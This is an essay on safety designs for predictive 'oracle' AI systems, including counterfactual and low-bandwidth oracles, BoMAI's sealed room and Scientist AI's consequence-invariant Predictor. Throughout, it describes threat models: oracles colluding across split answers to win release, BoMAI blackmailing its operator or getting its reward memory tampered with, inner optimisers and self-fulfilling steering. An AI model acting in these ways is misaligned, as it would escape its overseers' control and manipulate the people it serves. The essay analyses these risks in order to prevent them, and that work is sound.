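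Hubinger and colleagues also considered asking a predictor directly for a world in which people ignore its output. Ignoring a powerful predictor would be so strange that the model might treat it as evidence that a deceptive AI had already taken over. They therefore suggested that people commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a true random number generator produces a certain value, an approach they described as closely related to the counterfactual oracle. This is better, but the predictor might still treat that value as a sign that someone had tampered with the generator. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle is less exposed to this problem because its training includes many real erasures in ordinary worlds.

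Neither version deals with other predictors. Another AI may try to guess what the erased answer said, and people may read that guess, so the answer can still affect the outcome indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world would probably have to contain no powerful AI systems. The safest option they discuss is to ask only for work that humans could plausibly have produced.

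### The score has no term for harm

If all these objections are met and someone asks the counterfactual oracle the toxin question, E(F | E) is the probability that the recipe works. An oracle that estimates this probability at 0.7 reports 0.7.

If the same steps produced a harmless dye instead of the toxin, with the same probability, the best answer would again be 0.7 and the expected reward would be the same. The reward R = I_E · S(F, o) depends only on the draw, the outcome of the reaction and the reported number, not on who asked or what they intend to do. If a poisoner reads the answer, the reward for that episode is already zero, and using the answer doesn't change it. In scored episodes, nobody has read the answer, so no poisoning can follow from it.

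Changing the erasure rate or using a different proper scoring rule would not alter this. An oracle that skewed its answer to discourage a poisoner would lower its expected score in the erased episodes, so training would correct the change like any other error.

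## Other designs that remove the oracle's stake in outcomes

Erasure is one way to stop an oracle from gaining by what its answers do. Designers can also restrict what the oracle may say, change the model it uses to choose an answer, leave some effects out of its score, or end its reward before the answer reaches the outside world. These designs differ in what the oracle can still predict, which affects what kind of hazard screen is possible.

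### A list of answers vetted in advance

The low-bandwidth oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, must choose its output from a list of permitted answers. People check the list beforehand and remove anything that might lead to the oracle's release. The most extreme list contains only "yes" and "no", and neither word is likely to persuade a supervisor to release the oracle. To allow more general answers, the operators can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only messages shorter than that.

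People read every answer, and the oracle receives a reward for each one. Suppose the list contains the companies on a stock exchange and the question is which will perform best over the next week. If the company that the oracle names finishes in position r, the reward is

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies. Naming the best company earns 1 and naming the worst earns 0.

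Human judgement can replace the formula. To find out which of several research projects is most likely to succeed, the operators can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this comparison to be entirely subjective, whereas their counterfactual oracle needs questions whose answers a machine can grade.

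The list does not make the oracle consequence-blind. Release would still earn the highest reward, but no permitted answer leads to it. Smaller effects can still influence which answer the oracle gives, because people act on the answer before the reward arrives. The design therefore works best for questions whose outcome doesn't depend on the answer, or at least for questions that are *top answer preserving*. The list for such a question includes a blank answer, ∅, and the answer that would score best if the oracle stayed silent is also the one that scores best when people read it:

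argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)), with o′ ranging over L.

Suppose 26 companies will make profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to zero if the oracle stays silent. If naming a company raises its profit by 3%, company 2 would make only 24.72 if named, so company 1 remains the only best answer. If naming a company raises its profit by 10%, company 2 would make 26.4 if named, and company 3 would make 25.3. The oracle can then earn the full reward by naming any of the first three, because whichever it names will come first. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst to ask, because the oracle may be determining the outcome rather than describing it.

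The bank question from the earlier example also fails the test. If the oracle stays silent, "the bank will survive" is right 70% of the time, but if it publishes "the bank will fail", that answer is right 99% of the time. The toxin question passes because no answer changes the chemistry.

### Two safe halves of a dangerous message

The low-bandwidth oracle, like the counterfactual oracle, needs an episodic reward. If its objective covered a series of questions, the oracle could spread a dangerous message over several answers, all of them on the list.

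Several oracles can produce the same result together. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the operators are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle chooses from a list L of 32 vetted answers, but people read the two outputs together as one of the 1,024 pairs in L × L, and nobody has vetted the pairs. If one of those pairs would get both oracles released, each oracle has an incentive to supply its half.

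The operators can prevent the two oracles from colluding if they can check the first half of the answer separately. They run the first oracle, verify its output, reward it and shut it down before they start the second, so the first oracle has nothing to gain from what the second one writes. Suppose the operators want to know which of 1,024 water samples contains a pollutant. The first five bits of the answer identify a batch of 32 samples, and testing a mixture of those samples shows whether the batch is the right one. If the first half of an answer makes sense only with the second half, the operators cannot check it separately, and the oracles can collude.

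### When "yes" is the hazard

The list is useful as a hazard screen because people can vet it before the oracle runs. Their judgement about harm never enters the oracle's score, so it gives the oracle no stake in the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke vet the list only to guard against escape, but the people vetting it could also remove answers with dangerous content, such as a pathogen's genome.

Vetting a list of allowed answers is not enough, as the toxin question shows. Suppose the oracle can answer only "yes" or "no". Nobody vetting the list would object to either word, but if a poisoner asks whether X, Y and Z will produce a deadly toxin, "yes" confirms that the recipe works. One bit is enough because the question already contains the rest of the information. The hazard lies in the question and answer together, so people who vet only the answers will miss it, just as people who vetted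 L missed the dangerous pair in L × L.

Vetting the answers separately for each question doesn't solve the problem either. If the operators remove "yes" from the list for the toxin question, the oracle can only say "no" or stay silent, and a poisoner will infer that silence means "yes". The operators have to refuse the question before the oracle runs. This refusal depends only on the question, so it cannot reveal what the oracle would have answered, although it shows that the operators thought the procedure looked dangerous.

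Refusing the question also turns away the chemist who wants to avoid making the toxin by accident. And the operators must recognise the danger from the steps, without the oracle's help. A poisoner could leave out the word "toxin" and ask whether the procedure produces a molecule of a certain shape. Operators would let this question through unless they knew enough chemistry to recognise the danger, in which case they might not need the oracle to answer it.

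### Hiding the answer only in the model

A screen that draws on the oracle's own knowledge needs an oracle that can forecast the effects of its answers. Holtman's design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* comes closer to providing one. He distinguishes the *learning world*, in which the system displays answers and records what happens, from the *planning world*, a model in which it chooses what to display. Designers can deliberately make the planning world differ from the real one.

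The system uses its record of past states and displayed texts to learn how the world changes after a text appears on the screen. To plan, it models a world in which people always see a blank screen and predicts what will happen there. It scores each candidate answer by how well it describes this predicted future, then displays the best one on the real screen. A candidate answer affects its score but not the modelled world, so the system cannot gain by choosing a self-fulfilling prophecy.

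The erasure happens only in the planning world, so the operators never have to hide a real answer. With a counterfactual oracle, by contrast, users lose a small share of their answers, which may matter when a question is urgent and they cannot ask it again.

But hidden answers also gave the counterfactual oracle training data. Holtman notes that the system must predict what follows a blank screen, though blank screens never occur naturally in its record. He interprets real erasures as a form of exploration, in which a system tries an action to learn its effects.

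This can go wrong, as it does for Company 20 in the toy market, which makes a profit of 6 if nobody sees a forecast. Suppose the record contains public forecasts of 6 and 8, followed by profits of 7.8 and 9. A system that fits a straight line to these figures will correctly predict that a public forecast of zero leads to a profit of 4.2. But that figure is wrong for a blank screen, which leaves the profit at 6. The profit is lower after a public forecast of zero because the forecast is bad news for the company.

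Holtman suggests that a more sophisticated learner could learn from occasions when people received an answer to a different question. If the screen showed a forecast for company 3 and investors learned nothing from it about company 20, company 20's profit is good evidence about what happens without a forecast. This works less well when the answers to different questions are related, as they often are in a market.

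The system can also predict what happens after people read an answer, since its record consists largely of such cases. Holtman does not describe a way to screen answers for hazard, but operators could do this by running the learned model again with the proposed answer displayed, to predict how many poisonings would follow. This forecast would rest on more evidence than the forecast for a blank screen. But a record of ordinary questions may contain no poisonings, and the model would then have to infer the danger from its general knowledge of chemistry and people.

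### Rewards that leave out some effects

Designers can change the reward instead of the model in which the system plans. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes several ways to stop an agent from trying to influence a chosen event. The methods need only simple changes to the reward, so designers can use them without fully understanding it.

The running example is a robot at a concert. It is supposed to give wristbands only to guests who are old enough to drink, and it later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. A human checks the identity of 1% of the guests. When the robot's reward includes the drinks it serves, it gives everyone a wristband so it can serve more drinks. If it gets a reward only for guests a human checks, it behaves as if a human checked every guest, and gives wristbands only to those it classifies as old enough.

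The paper calls this *effective disbelief*, because the agent acts as if a certain event could not happen. Let X be that event and let q be the probability that X does not occur. An agent that thinks X is impossible maximises E(R | not X). An agent that receives R when X does not occur, and zero when it does, maximises

q · E(R | not X).

If the agent cannot change q, both agents rank their options in the same order. The counterfactual oracle is an example, where X is the event that people read its answer and q is the erasure rate.

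Effective disbelief depends on the event being *unriggable*, meaning that the agent cannot affect its probability. Suppose the oracle's estimate is 0.7, so that under the quadratic score it expects −0.21 in an erased episode and zero in any other. At an erasure rate of 1%, its expected reward is −0.0021. If some wording could prevent erasures by interfering with the random draw, the oracle would do better to use it, since its reward would then be zero. With a scoring rule that gives positive scores, it would instead gain by making erasures more frequent. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* adds that designers must work with the agent's estimates of these probabilities when they differ from the true ones. An oracle that wrongly believes it can influence the draw may still try to.

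A different method, the *policy counterfactual*, makes the reward depend on what would have happened if the agent had followed a default policy. The robot's reward for serving a guest depends on whether that guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identities, so handing out extra wristbands no longer increases its reward. For an oracle, an obvious default is to give no answer.

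### Counting only the direct effect of an answer

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, develop this idea into a general objective. They call part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. People's political beliefs may be an example. The agent's score leaves out any effect of its action that passes through the delicate part. If a is the action, ā is a default action and Z is the delicate part of the world, the agent maximises

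U(a, Z_ā),

the result of doing a while Z develops as it would have done after ā.

In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent could push that person into a river. An ordinary reward maximiser pushes the person in and takes the short path. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate and calculate the reward as though the person stayed on the path, the agent gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way round. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. It still responds to changes in the delicate state, but has no incentive to cause them.

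Farquhar and colleagues do not apply the method to oracles, but their definition fits the beliefs of an oracle's readers, and a blank answer could serve as the default. For company 20, a published forecast of 10.5 comes exactly true, so its squared error is zero. A forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8 and a squared error of 3.24. If the score ignores the forecast's effect on readers, it compares both forecasts with a profit of 6. The forecast of 10.5 then has an error of 20.25 and the forecast of 6 has an error of zero, so the oracle does best by reporting 6. If investors had already become nervous for some other reason, the score would still reflect that.

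To calculate such a score, designers have to estimate what readers would have done after a blank answer. The most principled option is to simulate the whole system under a default policy. Designers who cannot do this can assume a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or hold it at its current value. Farquhar and colleagues show that when an action has effects over more than one time step, experiments alone generally cannot identify the required quantity. Simulations or additional causal assumptions can. Observing the delicate state also helps, but this is difficult when the state consists of beliefs. An oracle scored after real erasures avoids much of this difficulty because no one reads the answer.

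The objective also does nothing to prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on a simulated population of recommendation systems, which suggested articles to ten types of user. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, and every ten steps the best systems replaced the worst. This selection favours systems that make their users more predictable. Treating preferences as delicate slowed but did not stop the change in users' tastes, and it did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics repeatedly.

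Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but survives careless handling. The toxin question fails this condition because a correct answer could lead to poisonings as a side effect, which the score ignores.

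If the system can model how readers would react to the answer and to a blank screen, a hazard screen can estimate this side effect by comparing the two forecasts. For company 20, the difference is 7.8 − 6 = 1.8, the amount readers add to the profit. For the toxin question, it would be the expected number of additional poisonings. The training score must exclude this difference, or the oracle's score will again depend on readers' reactions.

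### A sealed room and a short horizon

The remaining design lets a person read and grade the answer, but fixes the reward before that person can affect the outside world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes such a system, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it displays a text of limited length, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to leave, the door opens only after the computer has given the system a reward of zero for each remaining step of the episode.

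BoMAI maximises only the reward for the current episode. It may know a great deal about the outside world, but it cannot increase its reward by persuading the operator to do something there, because the operator stays behind a locked door until the reward is final. Holtman describes a related planner that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. Effects within those steps still count towards its score, even if they occur in the outside world.

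This arrangement rules out many forecasting questions. The operator cannot grade a prediction of a share price three months from now, because the episode will end long before the price is known. BoMAI is better suited to tasks that the operator can judge in the room, such as constructing an argument or proposing a research agenda. The reward then depends on the operator's opinion, so BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it has an incentive to be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise a correct answer.

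BoMAI's designers consider deception inside the room a fault that people can correct by trial and error. If a proposal turns out to be flawed, a better-informed team can return with the next one and ask BoMAI for the best argument against it. The designers worry more about blackmail, because BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. But BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after he leaves.

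Another difficulty is that BoMAI has to learn where its reward comes from. It might conclude that the reward is the number the operator types, or that it is whatever number the computer's memory finally contains. In the second case, it could gain by getting someone to tamper with the memory later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both explanations fit all the evidence.

Cohen and colleagues try to favour the harmless explanation by penalising models of the world that use a lot of memory during an episode. They reason that a model needs more memory if it includes events outside the room while the episode is running. Each extra memory cell multiplies the model's initial weight by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand. The researchers assume that sufficiently accurate but harmful models always need more memory than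 a perfectly accurate one. From this they prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1.

The proof does not cover what happens before then. Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that the system should learn that opening the door ends its reward before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. The evidence for the memory assumption is also slight. It comes from a public leaderboard where, among the better-performing agents, those in larger environments used more memory. The algorithm needs far too much computation to run, because it has to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

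The door is a natural place to screen answers for hazard, because an operator who receives a dangerous "yes" can keep it to himself. But if the operator is the poisoner, the sealed room offers no protection, because he can memorize the answer and leave. An honest operator must judge answers that the system chose because they would convince him. Asking BoMAI how dangerous an answer would be outside the room doesn't solve this problem, because its reward for that forecast would also depend on how convincing he found it.

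In the table comparing the designs, indifference methods and direct-effect objectives share a row because both can leave readers' reactions out of the score. Of the screens, only advance vetting and the operator's presence in the room come from the published designs. The others are possible additions.

| Design | What it removes | What the system can still predict | Hazard screen it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
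| Low-bandwidth oracle | Answers that could lead to its release | The outcome, including readers' reactions to its answer | People vet the answers and refuse dangerous questions before it runs |
| Counterfactual planning | The answer's effect on the world in which the system plans | What follows a blank screen and, in a separate run, what follows the answer | A second run of the model forecasts harm with the answer on display |
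| Indifference methods and direct-effect objectives | Any gain in score from readers' reactions | Outcomes with and without those reactions, if its model covers both | A comparison of the two forecasts estimates the harm done through readers |
| Boxed short-horizon agent | Any gain in reward from events after the door opens | The operator's reactions and, with enough knowledge, events outside | The operator decides which answers leave the room |

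## Training a predictor without feedback from its effects

The designs described so far start with an oracle that may already have preferences and arrange its incentives so that those preferences do no harm. Bengio and colleagues instead want to train the Predictor of Scientist AI so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences about the world in the first place. To do this, they change the data it learns from, the answer it is trained to give, and the information that can affect the training signal.

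### Facts and reported claims

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in human-written text. People write to persuade, sell and defend themselves, so a model that imitates their text may pick up their aims along with their facts. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that this imitation could explain some behaviour that serves no user's goal, such as AI systems breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems.

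LawZero's remedy is *contextualisation*, which rewrites the data before the Predictor trains on them. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven theorems become factual statements. Nearly everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the false claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s² becomes a true record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated this in 2025. If someone flooded the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat", an ordinary model would learn to repeat it. According to Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues in *The Scientist AI*, a model trained on contextualised data would only learn more about the people who say it.

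The Predictor also has to estimate whether a claim is true, although the data rarely show this conclusively. A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that could account for each record, and these must include the claim itself. If somebody posts that a procedure yields a toxin, possible explanations are that it does, that the author is boasting, or that the author is copying someone else. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these explanations and learns from how well they account for the data.

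As an illustration, suppose that one in ten such procedures works, and that people post claims of success for 80% of those that work and 40% of those that don't. The probability that a procedure with such a post works is then

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.18.

The Predictor should treat it as certain that somebody claimed the procedure worked, but assign a low probability to the claim being true. A model that imitates text would be more likely to continue the post as though the procedure worked.

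Hubinger and colleagues feared that a predictor might reproduce the text of a hostile AI. Contextualisation also helps with this problem, because the Predictor estimates whether a statement is true and treats a deceptive text as evidence about its author. This works only if factual statements have the same meaning for the Predictor as for its users. When a listener asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio (2025) said in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that he could not completely rule out that the meaning of these unobserved statements would drift. The technical paper also states what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

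### The answer that the evidence supports

The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement deserves once all the evidence has been taken into account. The calculation for the toxin post was a small example. In general, for a statement y in a context x, the target is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where Dₙ is the dataset of n contextualised records and P₀ is the prior, a starting distribution over possible causal models of the world. Bengio and colleagues want a broad prior that favours models with short descriptions. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly, so the Predictor, Q, is a neural network that approximates it. Its training objective, J, is zero only if Q gives the same answer as Pₙ to every query, and positive otherwise.

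Once the prior and the dataset are fixed, the target is fixed too, and nothing that happens after an answer is released can change it. This removes the incentive to publish 0.99 in the bank example, because the bank's collapse would not enter the Predictor's score.

Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest, meaning that its answers are calibrated and serve no strategy. It can still be wrong if the data are sparse or the prior is poor. It also does not seek more evidence. Fornasiere and colleagues expect the system to average over two theories that fit all past observations equally well, whereas a human scientist might look for an experiment to decide between them.

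### What the training signal may contain

The training process can still be harmful when its target is harmless, so Requirement 3.36 of the technical paper restricts that process. The objective, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep must not favour or penalise a Predictor because of the effects of its released answers. This covers actual, predicted and desired effects.

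The requirement excludes rewarding answers that users like, as well as some ordinary engineering practices. Suppose engineers release two saved versions of a bank forecaster for a month each, then keep the one with the smaller errors. If one version tends to publish alarming forecasts that cause bank runs and so come true, it may win the comparison, even though nobody meant to reward bank runs. Bengio and colleagues allow engineers to choose between saved versions only by measures computed from the fixed dataset.

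Bengio would exclude anticipated interactions with the world from training, as well as actual ones. He warns against optimising for future prediction errors, because a system could reduce those errors by influencing engineers to give it more computing power. It could discover this strategy without trying it during training, if it had a good enough model of the engineers.

Engineers may still learn from what happens after release. They can add the events, as ordinary contextualised records, to a larger dataset for a later training run. The first Predictor gains nothing from this, but its successor learns from a world that the first one has influenced, much like the stock predictor trained on prices that its own customers had moved. The successor's records can at least include the published forecast, so it can treat the forecast as a cause of the price. Bengio and colleagues also say that deployment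 outcomes must not shape the selection of future Predictors. Read strictly, this seems to forbid a company from abandoning a line of Predictors because their released forecasts had unwelcome results, a rule that any company would find hard to keep.

### Relabelling the future

A rule about training signals does not show that a preference could not enter by some less obvious route. Bengio and colleagues therefore also define consequence invariance as a symmetry. They consider all possible worlds, each a complete account of which statements are true, and relabellings σ that exchange worlds with one another. A permitted relabelling must leave the past alone, including the training data and anything that could have caused them. It must also preserve the prior, so each event changes places with one that was equally probable. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers do not change under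 any such relabelling:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

Suppose an official will toss a fair coin tomorrow to decide which of two otherwise identical firms gets a contract. One relabelling swaps heads with tails, along with everything that follows from each. An invariant Predictor must give both firms the same chance of winning, and must give the first firm the same chance of expanding after heads as the second after tails. Not every event can be swapped with its opposite. Rain and dry weather in Montreal next January, for example, are not equally probable given past weather, and they have different consequences.

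The Bayesian posterior passes this test. Because σ leaves Dₙ alone and preserves P₀,

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy, σx, Dₙ) / P₀(σx, Dₙ) = P₀(y, x, Dₙ) / P₀(x, Dₙ) = Pₙ(y | x).

A Predictor that answers 0.5 to everything is also invariant, so invariance does not imply accuracy. A partly trained network will almost certainly not be invariant, because its errors will not be symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues therefore require invariance of the training process rather than of every Predictor produced along the way. Relabelling a Predictor Q with σ must leave its score unchanged, so J(σQ) = J(Q), and training must be as likely to take σQ to σQ′ as to take Q to Q′.

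An objective that rewards effects breaks this rule. Suppose two Predictors are equally accurate, but the objective scores one higher because releasing its answers tends to leave the first firm better off than the second. If σ swaps the firms' fortunes, the objective should now score the other Predictor higher. But an invariant objective gives each Predictor the same score before and after the swap, so their ranking cannot change. Bengio and colleagues present this as an argument rather than a proof, and they have not worked out the exact relationship between the formal condition and Requirement 3.36.

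### A random walk with self-fulfilling forecasts

Their main example is a marker that starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the system publishes the probability that the marker will move right, and this forecast fulfils itself. If the system publishes 0.6, the marker moves right with probability 0.6. The real probability always stays between 0.25 and 0.75, so a more extreme forecast has no further effect. (The inequality printed in the paper reverses the influence of the forecast, but the paper's claim that every forecast within these limits is consistent requires the version given here.)

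Any forecast from 0.25 to 0.75 will be accurate, so accuracy cannot determine which one to publish. A system could therefore steer the marker toward position 3 without ever giving a false forecast, by publishing 0.75 whenever the marker was to the left of 3 and 0.25 whenever it was to the right.

Consequence invariance rules this out by means of a mirror. The relabelling swaps left and right by flipping the random numbers that drive the marker and replacing every published forecast q with 1 − q. This preserves the prior if all patterns of random numbers and all published forecasts were equally probable beforehand. If z is the marker's position, an invariant Predictor must satisfy

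Q(right | z) = Q(left | −z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

The forecasts at z and −z must therefore add up to 1, so the forecast at 0 must be 0.5. The table applies this condition to two example strategies.

| Position | Forecast of a step right, when steering to 3 | Forecast of a step right, when steering to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
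| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A Predictor that steers the marker to 3 fails the condition at position 0, where its forecast should be 0.5, and at −2 and 2, where its forecasts add up to 1.5 instead of 1. A Predictor that steers to 0 passes at every position. Mirroring turns steering towards 3 into steering towards −3, so an invariant Predictor cannot favour either. But 0 is its own mirror image, so a Predictor that always pushes the marker back to 0 treats left and right alike. The condition also permits a Predictor that pushes the marker towards 3 when it is on the right and towards −3 when it is on the left. Chance then largely decides which side the marker ends up on, but the Predictor still strongly influences how far from 0 it settles.

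In a second example, 0 has no special status. The marker moves around a circle, and after deployment a random shift makes every starting position equally likely. A relabelling can now exchange any position with any other, so an invariant Predictor cannot steer towards any of them.

Both examples depend on the prior, and the symmetry can be no more neutral than the prior's assumptions. If the prior had been certain that the system would publish the forecasts that steer the marker to 3, the mirror would no longer preserve the prior, and a Predictor that gave those forecasts would count as invariant. Bengio and colleagues point out that any definition that the Bayesian posterior satisfies must be sensitive to the prior in this way.

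Real outcomes may also lack a symmetric counterpart. A bank's failure and its survival generally have different probabilities and lead to different worlds, so no permitted relabelling simply swaps them. Bengio and colleagues say that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether the system's language can express the alternatives, but they do not analyse this further. For an event like a bank run, the argument that the predictor will not steer the outcome therefore rests more on the restricted training signal than on the symmetry.

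### Questions about its own answers

A disinterested Predictor can still forecast the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues separate its estimate, Q(y | x), from the answer that the system releases, which they write Q̃(y | x). The released answer is an event in the world like any other, so the Predictor can estimate what would follow from it. In the toxin example, an interventional query might be

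Q(a poisoning occurs | do(Q̃(toxin | X, Y, Z) = 0.7)).

This is the probability of a poisoning if the system released the number 0.7. The "do" means that the number is set from outside, so it is not evidence for the recipe. It may change the Predictor's forecasts of the future but not its beliefs about the past. If the Predictor instead conditioned on a careful system having released a high probability, it might infer that the system had good evidence for the recipe and become more confident in it.

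Fornasiere and colleagues describe training questions of the same kind, in which the Predictor estimates how likely Y would be if it answered q, even though it might give a different answer. Training repeats the question for several values of q. Because the question supplies the value, the Predictor cannot gain by choosing a convenient one. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate replies remains an open problem.

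Training on such questions could bring consequences back into the signal. If gradient descent, in reducing the error on forecasts of consequences, could also alter the Predictor's explanation of past data, the explanation might change to suit the forecasts. Bengio and colleagues offer a construction that they consider sufficient to satisfy Requirement 3.36:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

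Q_past contains the Predictor's beliefs about the data, their causes and the mechanisms that explain them. Q_future contains its forecasts of later events, including the effects of released answers. The first term fits the explanations to the data, and the second derives forecasts from them. The *stop-gradient* operator, sg, passes the value of Q_past forward but treats it as a constant when training calculates corrections. Forecasts can therefore depend on the explanations without training changing the explanations to suit the forecasts.

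In the toy market of 26 companies, suppose the Predictor has learned from past data that publishing a forecast adds 60% of the forecast's value to a company's profit. A company that would have made 6 without publication should then make 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. If the Predictor's current forecast for that case is 9, training without the stop-gradient could remove the inconsistency by lowering the forecast to 7.8, by raising the learned effect from 60% to 80% (since 4.2 + 0.8 × 6 = 9), or by doing some of each. The stop-gradient lets training correct only the forecast.

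The construction assumes that the causal mechanisms in the past data also govern the future. Bengio and colleagues have not analysed whether it satisfies the formal symmetry. It may also be difficult to apply in practice, because the formula treats explanations and forecasts as separate quantities. If one network produces both, correcting its forecasts can change weights that its explanations also use. The first term would push the explanations back towards the data, but the stop-gradient alone would not prevent the corrections from affecting them.

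### Forecasting 6 or 10.5

For the company that would make 6 if nobody read a forecast, the counterfactual oracle says 6, and the company makes 7.8 once the public reads it. Scientist AI can ask what profit would follow from each number it might publish. Its Predictor gives probabilities for true-or-false statements, so it would need many such statements to describe a profit, but the reasoning is the same. If the system publishes q, the profit will be

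0.7 × 6 + 0.6q = 4.2 + 0.6q.

A forecast q remains true after publication only if the resulting profit equals q. Setting q = 4.2 + 0.6q gives 0.4q = 4.2, so q = 10.5. This value is a *fixed point*. One way to find it is to start with a forecast of 6 and repeatedly replace the forecast with the profit that publishing it would produce, which gives 7.8, then 8.88, then about 9.53. Each repetition reduces the distance to 10.5 by 40%.

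Before anything is published, the Scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor, searches by trying different values of q and comparing the replies. The Predictor answers each question separately and earns no reward for the number the Scaffold finally releases. It can also predict what would happen if the system released nothing, and that prediction is again 6. Scientist AI can therefore produce the counterfactual oracle's answer as well as the self-consistent one.

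In this example, the more accurate forecast also has more influence on the company's profit. Publishing 6 raises profit by 1.8 and is off by the same amount, while publishing 10.5 raises profit by 4.5 and is exactly right. An investor might prefer the accurate forecast, but a regulator who wants to know the company's underlying condition might prefer the forecast of 6.

The toy market has one fixed point for each company because profits respond smoothly and less than fully to the forecast. The bank example had two, at 0.3 and 0.99. A question may also have none. Suppose a company will make 10 if the forecast is 8 or less, but a higher forecast attracts a competitor and reduces its profit to 5. No forecast can then come true. Bengio and colleagues would let the Scaffold choose a forecast that comes as close as possible to satisfying the condition. Here it would publish 8, which misses the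 actual profit by 2.

If there are several fixed points, the Scaffold has to choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the prediction that commits the system to the least about the future. They also permit a choice based on predicted harm, which puts a preference about outcomes into the code around the Predictor but does not change the Predictor's training.

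### Does disinterest make forecasts worse?

Heitzig objects that the counterfactual oracle forecasts a world in which no one reads its forecasts. This objection is weaker against Scientist AI, because the Predictor can model its readers even though it is not rewarded for influencing them.

But the Predictor still has to learn how readers respond to forecasts. Its dataset is complete before it releases anything, so the first Predictor has no record of people reacting to its own forecasts. It must generalise from their reactions to economists, pollsters and other AI systems, and people may trust a highly accurate machine more than any of these. If it underestimates their reaction, its forecast will not be self-consistent. The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem by learning from real erasures, but it can do so only because it answers an easier question.

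A fixed dataset also goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues allow the surrounding code to search databases and supply new documents as context, if it contextualises them first. The Predictor can then use new facts in its answers without being updated, but correcting its errors about how readers behave may require another training run.

### Goals that nobody rewarded

A more serious objection is that a capable network might acquire goals that its training never rewarded. Accurate prediction is demanding, so a system that pursued it persistently might find uses for more data or computing power. Training could also produce an inner optimiser, a part of the network that searches for ways to achieve its own aim.

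Bengio and colleagues reply that neither end of the training process has such a goal. A randomly initialised network lacks the coordination to pursue one, and the Bayesian posterior describes agents but is not itself an agent. For the stages in between, Bengio uses an analogy with Go. If only about 1% of moves are good enough at each turn, a player choosing at random has a 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, chance of making 100 good moves in a row. He argues that predictors capable of pursuing a difficult goal against human resistance are similarly rare, and that training is unlikely to find one by accident.

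The rarity of dangerous predictors among random networks is little evidence that training won't find one. Accurate weather forecasters are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training can find one because the training signal leads towards it. The argument therefore depends on no signal, even an accidental one, leading towards dangerous predictors. This is harder to establish for a system that must predict people and other AI systems, because predicting them well requires representing plans, deception and the pursuit of power, and some of the same machinery might serve a goal of the system's own. Training would not have to reward that goal directly if the easiest accurate network to find happened to contain it.

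Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that training could still produce a network that distorts its answers in pursuit of a goal. They expect such a network to lose accuracy, and they require the Explainer to put its reasoning into statements that people can inspect, though they acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs it never expresses in language. Their safety theorem assumes a limit on how far training accidentally favours dangerous Predictors. Withholding feedback about the effects of the Predictor's answers makes that assumption more plausible but does not prove it.

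The people who choose the data and the prior could also introduce a goal. They might choose a dataset that leads an honest Bayesian to conclusions whose publication would benefit them. Bengio and colleagues think this would be difficult to arrange and very unlikely to happen by accident, but their argument does not cover deliberate attacks of this kind.

### Testing for a missing preference

Bengio and colleagues concede that consequence invariance is difficult to test or certify from a system's answers alone. An outside auditor who wants to know whether a finished Predictor has a stake in outcomes must look for a violation of this invariance. This means first identifying a relabelling that exchanges two equally probable futures, then showing that the Predictor treats them differently.

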